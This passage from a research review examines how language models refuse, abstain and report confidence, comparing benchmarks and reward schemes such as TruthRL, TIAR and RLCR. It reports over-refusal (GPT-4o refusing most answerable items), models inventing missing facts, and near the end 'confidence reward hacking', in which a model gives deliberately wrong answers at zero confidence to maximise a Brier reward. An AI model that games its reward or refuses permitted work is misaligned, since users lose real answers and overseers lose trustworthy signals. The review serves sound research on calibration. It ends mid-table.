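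All the answerable items had mild alterations designed to induce refusals, so the 62.8% figure does not describe GPT-4o's behavior on ordinary passages.

Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer or refusal on a five-level scale. ECE was between 0.226 and 0.519 for refusals and between 0.406 and 0.580 for answers. Models chose the highest level for at least 73% of their responses. Claude Sonnet 4, the best-calibrated model, was right 68.5% of the time when it chose that level. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, and many refusals were marked wrong only because the reason was wrong. When GPT-4o was right to refuse, it gave the right reason just 54.1% of the time. The calibration results therefore reflect how hard it is to classify flaws in a passage, and we cannot compare them directly with ECE on factual questions.

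Muhamed and colleagues claim that refusal and answer accuracy "scale independently" as models grow. They base this on three older families of open models.

| Family | Sizes tested | Accuracy on answerable items | Accuracy on items to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | jumped from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4 and 7 billion | below 17% at every size |
| OLMo-2 | 1 to 32 billion | peaked at 52.4% at 7 billion, then fell | rose steadily from 5.1% to 19.3% |
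| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | fell slightly | roughly tripled |

The two columns show different patterns, but the first is a poor measure of knowledge because the answer is in the passage and a model loses credit whenever it refuses an answerable item. Among the leading models, fewer than 3% of all responses were wrong or low-quality answers to answerable questions, so nearly all the lost accuracy came from over-refusal. The Llama result could simply mean that the larger model is more cautious, which would lower the first column and raise the second. Small models may also fail because they read poorly or misuse the refusal codes. The results show that larger models do not reliably refuse better on this test, but not that refusal is independent of what a model knows.

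### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The main measure is the share of these questions that a model refuses to answer. Asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing also counts as a refusal.

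More accurate models were not consistently better at refusing when they should. They refused more often on math problems with the necessary facts removed, but less often on questions about events that had changed since their training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that size made almost no difference on average.

The study also tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of steps before answering. For two of them, the comparison included the standard model each was built from: Llama 3.3 70B for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and Qwen 2.5 32B for s1.1. The models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, so these can't explain differences in their results. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable math and science questions, but they refused unanswerable questions 24% less often on average.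 The drop appeared even in math and science, where they often made up the missing facts and then solved the resulting problem.

When s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its refusals stayed about the same on one math dataset and became rarer on another. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is the training reward, which favors definite answers. Refusals also declined in Tülu 3, a separate series of models, after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

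The models may have refused less often without becoming worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Their reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a later paper, finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to refuse. A system prompt describing when to refuse made both standard and reasoning models refuse more, without many additional over-refusals. These findings suggest that models refused less at least partly because reasoning training raised their cutoff for refusing. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report how often models refuse rather than how well they rank questions, so their main result cannot distinguish a higher cutoff from a weaker ability to recognize unanswerable questions.

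The evidence also rests on only two pairs of models, and the language model that identified refusals agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. Other experiments also found little effect from turning on or extending reasoning in a model already trained to reason. Pan and colleagues measured an index of 0.34 for Qwen3-32B both with and without its reasoning mode. In RefusalBench, up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

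### Stating low confidence instead of refusing

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including more recent ones, and asked for a confidence figure with every answer. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions cover spatial reasoning, calculation, recall of exact words from books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question has four options, so a model that is only guessing should state 25% confidence.

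The last column below gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. This is the p(1 − p) term from the earlier breakdown of the Brier score, so a model can beat it only through discrimination.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
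| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that accuracy and calibration diverge, since the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Across all 15 models, however, their published results show a strong relationship. Accuracy has a correlation of −0.90 with the Brier score and −0.79 with ECE, so the more accurate models generally had smaller calibration errors.

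Part of the relationship between accuracy and calibration is built into the measures. The Brier score contains the term p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, and this term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. ECE does not contain that term, but if several models all state 90% confidence on most questions, the most accurate will have the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, even if none of them gives lower confidence to its wrong answers. Comparing each model's score with the score it would get by stating the same confidence every time helps account for this. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its constant-confidence score by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.040, although Gemini was more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing, and Flash-Lite would have done far better by stating 55% every time.

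Models with nearly equal accuracy could also differ greatly in calibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both right on about 69% of questions, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. It was 0.121 at high effort, but the difference between standard and high was well within the variation between runs.

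Claude and Gemini 3.x models almost never refused in this test. When uncertain, they chose an option and stated a lower confidence. OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused more often, mainly on the questions about exact words in books. Most of those refusals were about copyright rather than a lack of knowledge.

The format of a test strongly affects how often a model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of SimpleQA questions when Pan and colleagues allowed it to, but gave a usable answer to all 600 prompts in ConfidenceBench, where the instructions asked for one of four letters and a probability. The probability can warn users about a doubtful answer, but only if the interface shows it. ConfidenceBench does not measure whether the models it tests would refuse the right questions if given the option.

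### Accuracy and wrong answers in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual recall in many fields, separates correct answers, wrong answers and refusals for some current models. Its main index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many correct answers as wrong ones. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the earlier scoring rule. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

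In August 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, first in both accuracy and its main index. If the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, subtracting it from accuracy gives the percentage wrong, and the model declined to answer the remaining questions.

| Model | Index | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Wrong as a share of wrong and refused |
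|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 37 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |

By this calculation, the most accurate model on the list still gave a wrong answer to more than three in five of the questions it failed to answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. But the rate leaves out over-refusals, and a model that refused everything would score 0%, so MiniCPM5-1B isn't necessarily the best at refusing.

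Earlier rankings also had different leaders for accuracy and hallucination rate. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The benchmark has since moved to a new version, so scores from different dates may not be comparable.

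Fable 5 scores higher than Opus 5 whatever the penalty for wrong answers, because it gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But whether it scores higher than a model that refuses every question depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its 65 correct answers per 100 questions would earn 65 points and its 22 wrong answers would lose 66, for a total of −1, while a model that never answered would score 0.

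## Do models refuse when their own confidence is low?

A model might refuse because its confidence is low or because the question resembles ones its training taught it to decline, and its refusal rate alone does not show which. Better confidence estimates can improve refusals only if refusals depend on confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for this dependence in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

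### Predicting refusals from confidence

In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 questions from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, with four options and no way to refuse. Confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled using 1,000 other questions to reduce ECE. In the second phase, the models were given the same questions with a fifth option for refusing. They were told that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had one.

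Kumaran and colleagues then used the confidence from the first phase to predict refusals in the second:

P(refuse) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The difficulty score is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly, so a higher score means an easier question. Two quantities describe the model's refusal rule:

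implied threshold = −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty)/β_C

softness = 1/|β_C|

The implied threshold is the confidence at which the model refuses half the time. Softness measures how gradually refusals decline as confidence rises, and a value near zero would mean a sharp cutoff. For Gemma, β₀ is 2.692, β_C is −5.575, β_D is −0.837 and average difficulty is 0.66, which gives a threshold of 0.38 and a softness of 0.18. At average difficulty, Gemma therefore refuses about 50% of the time at a confidence of 0.38, 27% at 0.56 and 12% at 0.74.

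The other models had higher implied thresholds, at 68% for Qwen, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's value is uncertain because the published coefficients for a version with confidence as the only predictor give 56%.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's refusals much better than any other factor Kumaran and colleagues tested. Pseudo-R², which is 0 when a predictor doesn't help and rises as predictions improve, was 0.106 for confidence, 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for the question's topic and wording, and 0.005 for how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. When they combined all the predictors, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other, but pseudo-R² was still only 0.139, so much of GPT-4o's refusal behavior remained unexplained. In Gemma, difficulty still had a clear effect after accounting for confidence.

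### Changing confidence inside the model

To test whether confidence causes refusals, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to refusing and 25 on which the preference was weak, then computed the vector by subtracting the second group's average activations from the first's. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

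They then added the vector, or its reverse, while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma refused 28% of them. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7%.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, attributed 67% of the change to a shift in probability from refusing to answering, and another 26% to a change in how often Gemma refused at a given confidence level. Adjusting for difficulty raised the first share to 71%.

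The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it refused exactly when refusing was more probable than any answer. Kumaran and colleagues used the gap between these probabilities both to build the vector and to measure the shift. A shift in the gap is therefore bound to predict refusals, and the vector may represent a tendency to refuse as well as a level of confidence.

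A follow-up by Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoids part of this problem. It built a steering vector from Gemma 4 31B activations recorded before the model saw any option to refuse. The vector contrasted answers that Gemma had rated with high and low confidence, excluding the part shared with token probabilities. Steering toward low confidence again increased refusals. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already refused only about 15% of the questions. This is better evidence that a state linked to confidence causes refusals, although it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

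### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. They added this threshold to the logistic model and calculated where each model would refuse half the time:

instructed threshold = shift + scale × confidence

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. The last column gives the instructed threshold at which a model that is 80% confident refuses half the time, which should be 80%.

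| Model | Scale | Shift | Softness (points) | Threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |

GPT-4o refused far too often. Even when instructed to answer if its confidence was above 46%, it refused about half the questions on which its confidence was 80%.

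The published values use a difficulty score of zero, as if GPT-4o had never answered the question correctly. DeepSeek looks nearly ideal at that setting, but at average difficulty its coefficients give about 97% instead of 76%, which would make it too willing to answer.

The instruction still had a strong effect. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence from the first phase influenced refusals about equally, and adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. Precision rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the threshold.

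Gemma's result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma refused less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma refuse every question at a threshold of 100%. The table shows Gemma's results with that prompt, which was selected because it produced refusals.

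### Following confidence and still missing errors

Refusing when confidence is low helps only to the extent that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The next table compares each model's results in the second phase with the results expected if it had refused the same number of questions at random. The last column gives the expected results, calculated by multiplying the share correct in the first phase by the share answered in the second.

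| Model | Correct, no refusals allowed | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct if refusals were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 27.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 37.0% |

All four models did better than random refusal, but by no more than about three correct answers per 100 questions. If GPT-4o had refused exactly the questions it would have gotten wrong, it would have refused 56.6% of them all and answered the other 43.4% correctly. The comparison is approximate, because giving models the option to refuse sometimes changed their top answer.

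Steering Gemma with the vector gave a similar result. Between the two extremes of steering, Gemma went from answering 33.5% of the questions to answering 93%, while its precision fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. By these figures, about half of the additional answers were right, so they were not much less accurate than the rest.

Part of the explanation is that refusals also depend on stated confidence, which predicts correctness less well than token probabilities do. After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. (The main text reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities, but the comparison of the two measures reports 0.746.)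 Similarly, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of ten models was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before training to improve their confidence reports.

Stated confidence still helped predict refusals in all four models after accounting for token probabilities, difficulty and the other predictors. Adding it raised pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064 in the second phase. If a model assigns the same token probability to its answers to two questions but rates one "Highly likely" and the other "Better than even", it will tend to refuse the second question more often, even if both answers are equally likely to be right.

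Rescaling stated confidence does not solve this problem. Kumaran and colleagues replaced each rating with the accuracy observed for that rating on separate questions. This reduced the ECE of stated confidence from at least 0.159 to at most 0.032 but did not improve its AUROC.

Kumaran asked models to answer questions, rate their confidence and then, in a separate prompt, either commit to the answer or refuse. Across four non-reasoning models and two datasets, stated confidence predicted refusals better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

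Stated confidence could predict refusals better than errors even if it were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model refused whenever that estimate fell below a cutoff, the estimate would predict its refusals perfectly but its errors only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted refusals (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

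This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects how willing a model is to stand by an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Consistent with this, a simple classifier applied to Gemma 4's activations just after it answered, before it saw the prompt about refusing, predicted whether it would later refuse with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, whose token probabilities near the end of the reasoning predicted correctness poorly.

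### Models that do not act on their confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten models almost never refused, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The prompt stated the same scoring rule as before, with a penalty λ of up to 100 points, and asked for a confidence figure. The researchers compared each model's decisions with those it would have made by applying the optimal threshold for each penalty to its stated confidence.

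The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties (λ) of 10 or more. At these penalties, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. Scores are divided by 1 + λ so that large penalties do not dominate the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions matching the rule | Actual score | Score if the rule had been applied |
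|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano would have avoided nearly all its losses by acting on the confidence it stated. If Qwen3-Next had done the same, it would still have scored far below zero, the score for refusing every question, because its stated confidence was often high enough for it to answer.

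Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to a gap between models' uncertainty estimates and their behavior. But all ten models had an ECE of at least 0.47 on this test, so poor calibration also contributed. The evidence that models separately fail to act on their confidence is clearer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the models were much better calibrated there, yet applying the rule still improved every model's score.

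Other studies also find a weak link between confidence and action. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of 16 models, reports that the models had some information about their own abilities but did not use it to control their decisions. According to *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), Ackerman (2025) used two games to test whether models act on internal confidence and found that they do so only to a limited extent, which varies with context.

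### Do the study designs explain the disagreement?

Kumaran and colleagues test whether a model refuses more often on questions where its confidence is lower. Wang and colleagues test whether it refuses more often when wrong answers carry a larger penalty, and whether its decisions match a particular threshold. A model that uses the same confidence cutoff at every penalty could pass the first test and fail the second. But this cannot fully explain why the studies' results differ, because a model that almost never refuses leaves hardly any refusals for confidence to predict.

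The choice of models in the first study also favored a positive result. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it refused only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Their conclusion therefore applies only to models that refuse often enough to analyze, which rules out some of those in the earlier comparisons.

The prompts also differed. In the fourth phase, the models received an explicit confidence threshold and could refuse by choosing a digit. Wang and colleagues asked for the models' best answer and gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold. Gemma ignored the threshold under one wording of the prompt and followed it under another, which suggests that such differences matter. But when Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence and refuse if it was too low, behavior barely changed.

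The prompt in the second phase suggested that some questions had no correct option, so a refusal could mean that the model had rejected all four options rather than that it was unsure. Kumaran repeated the later experiment without the cautious language. Models refused less often, but stated confidence still predicted refusals better than correctness. Kumaran tested this neutral prompt only on the non-reasoning models, and only with multiple-choice questions.

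Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, including on free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Across all tests, these models refused between 4% and 46% of the time, and always more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so multiple choice alone does not explain the positive results either. Wang and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash and Humanity's Last Exam, but they asked for the answer, the confidence and any refusal in one response, while Kumaran showed the model its finished answer and asked for a separate decision. Separating the decision from the answer may make models more willing to refuse, but neither study compared the two procedures on the same models and questions.

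## Can rewards make refusal, calibration and accuracy improve together?

Prompts and stated penalties only partly control when a model refuses, so developers also try to change this through training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. These scores, or rewards, can depend on whether the model refuses and how confident it says it is, as well as on whether its answer is correct.

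### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Many use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives five wrong answers and three refusals to a question. All eight rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one of the wrong answers had been correct, it would have a positive advantage, and the other seven responses would all have the same negative advantage. Training therefore makes refusals less likely on questions the model sometimes gets right, and doesn't favor them over wrong answers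 on questions it always gets wrong.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training made it less so. Later findings are mixed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. It also cites Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models were overconfident and could become more so with deeper reasoning.

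Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the correctness-only reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The higher accuracy could account for the whole fall in ECE, since a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would also have an ECE of 0.37 at 63.0% accuracy. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46.

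### TruthRL: scoring refusals above wrong answers

The simplest remedy is to give refusals their own reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of five wrong answers and three refusals, the refusals now have a positive advantage. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

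The researchers trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. For comparison, they also trained with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, which has the same effect in GRPO as rewards of 1 and 0. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, in that order.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | TruthRL |
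|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

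The correctness-only reward almost eliminated refusals and produced the most correct answers in every row. Per 100 questions, TruthRL produced 6 to 10 fewer correct answers than that reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. TruthRL produced more correct answers than the untrained model only for Llama with documents.

TruthRL's refusals were selective. If the correctness-only Llama with documents had refused questions at random until it answered as few as TruthRL did, it would have given about 33 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with TruthRL's 44. In the other three rows, TruthRL leads by a similar 9 to 12 correct answers. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL-trained Llama refused 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while the correctness-only version was wrong nearly every time.

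Larger models improved less. With Llama 3.3 70B, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, while correct answers stayed at about 51%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the refusal reward. If a refusal earns r, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with documents.

| Refusal reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct − wrong |
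|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a refusal reward of 0 gives the best balance. But their main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, follows the same rule as the training reward when a refusal earns 0. If the score subtracted 3 points for a wrong answer instead of 1, the model trained with a refusal reward of 0.5 would score highest, at about 3 points per 100 questions, compared with −2 for the model trained with 0.

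The choice of grader also affects how often a model refuses. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the model being trained refused about 96% of the questions and answered none correctly. A rigid check can reject correct answers because of their wording, and if it does so often enough, the model gets more reward by refusing than by answering.

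The evidence on calibration is weaker. Wei and colleagues grouped responses by confidence and found that, after training, there were fewer wrong answers among the confident responses. But the model also became more confident overall, and fewer confident mistakes do not show that its confidence matched its accuracy.

### TIAR: adjusting the refusal reward to difficulty

TruthRL gives every refusal the same reward, whether the question is easy or hard for the model. Wei and colleagues tried giving refusals a reward of 1 on questions the model had answered wrongly in all 256 samples taken before training. This slightly lowered the average score. They attribute the drop to the model's knowledge changing during training while the labels stayed fixed.

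Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, a different group from the designers of the Refusal Index, estimate difficulty during training instead. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, so they calculate the success rate s, the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. With rewards of 1 and −1, refusing avoids an expected loss of 1 − s and gives up an expected gain of s. The net value of refusing is therefore

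(1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s.

This is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

If this value were used directly as the refusal reward, raising it would also lower the advantage of a correct answer, because GRPO compares all the responses in a group. TIAR avoids this by computing the advantages with TruthRL's rewards and then adding 1 − 2s to the advantages of refusals alone. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals, the success rate s is 1/6, so TIAR adds 0.67 to the advantage of each refusal.

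| Response | Advantage with TruthRL | With 1 − 2s as the reward | With TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.12 | 1.54 | 2.12 |
| Wrong | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.71 |
| Refusal | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.37 |

When the direct version was tested on AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions described earlier, accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31% and refusal F1 rose by only 0.15 points.

The new reward doesn't change which questions the model should refuse. Under TruthRL, refusing earns 0 and answering earns 2s − 1 on average, so refusing is better by 1 − 2s. If refusing earns 1 − 2s instead of 0, the difference doubles, but it is still positive only when s is below 0.5. Any benefit must therefore come from a stronger learning signal.

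The measured benefit is small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and subsets, with almost the same average accuracy. On the six datasets in the main results, one for each category of unanswerable question, average F1 rose from 77.8 to 78.2 for Llama but fell from 86.0 to 85.3 for Qwen3-8B. The paper claims that TIAR has the best F1 in five of the six categories, but this fits its table only if a category counts when TIAR leads or ties on either model.

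Pan, Zhao and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, and the automatic judge agreed with human annotators only 82.3% of the time. An adjustment 0.3 times the usual size produced worse results than no adjustment, so differences of a point or less may be noise. The evaluation measured refusals and accuracy but not the calibration of stated confidence.

### RLCR: rewarding accurate confidence

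Damani and colleagues reward confidence directly. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), has the model answer, analyze its own uncertainty and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

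q² − (c − q)².

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals q, the chance that its answer is right. The average reward is then q², so an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36, compared with 0.20 if the model claims to be certain. Since q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several other rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with each one. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the training questions so that the model would often have reason to be uncertain. In the table, "other datasets" is the average over the same six datasets as before.

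| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Refusal reward | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy gained from the correctness-only reward. Its better AUROC is as important as its lower ECE, because rescaling the confidence scores could have fixed only the ECE.

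Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a refusal reward that gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, which are TruthRL's rewards on a different scale. They argue that such a reward can teach a model only whether its confidence is above the threshold for answering, not how confident to be. They add that a model that refuses hard questions may stop exploring ways to solve them. But their test favors RLCR, because they told the refusal-trained model never to refuse and asked it for confidence figures, which it had not learned to give. The test therefore compares the two methods' confidence figures but not their refusals.

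The gains varied with the model and the task. RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on math problems, its accuracy on math was about 73% with either RLCR or the correctness-only reward, but its ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness-only reward. A separate model trained to predict errors achieved the same ECE as RLCR and more often ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but it required running a second large model. On datasets outside math, accuracy was 50.9% with RLCR and 52.5% with the correctness-only reward.

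Better confidence estimates can also raise accuracy after training. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

### When better calibration destroys accuracy

RLCR needs the correctness term in its reward. With the Brier score alone, an answer with probability q of being right earns at most −q(1 − q) on average, which the model gets by honestly reporting q as its confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, that is −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible score, so the model can get a perfect score without trying to answer any question correctly.

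Damani and colleagues took a model with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and continued training it on the Brier score alone. It began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all fell to 0.00. When they applied the same reward only to the text in which the model analyzed and stated its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53.

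In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call it "confidence reward hacking" when a model makes deliberate errors so that its confidence looks accurate. They derive conditions that rule this out. Honest confidence must maximize the expected reward, and the reward for an honest answer must never fall as the chance of being right rises. A confident correct answer should also earn at least as much as an unconfident one, and a confident wrong answer should earn no more than an unconfident one. The table applies these conditions to five rewards.

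| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Can a deliberate error pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
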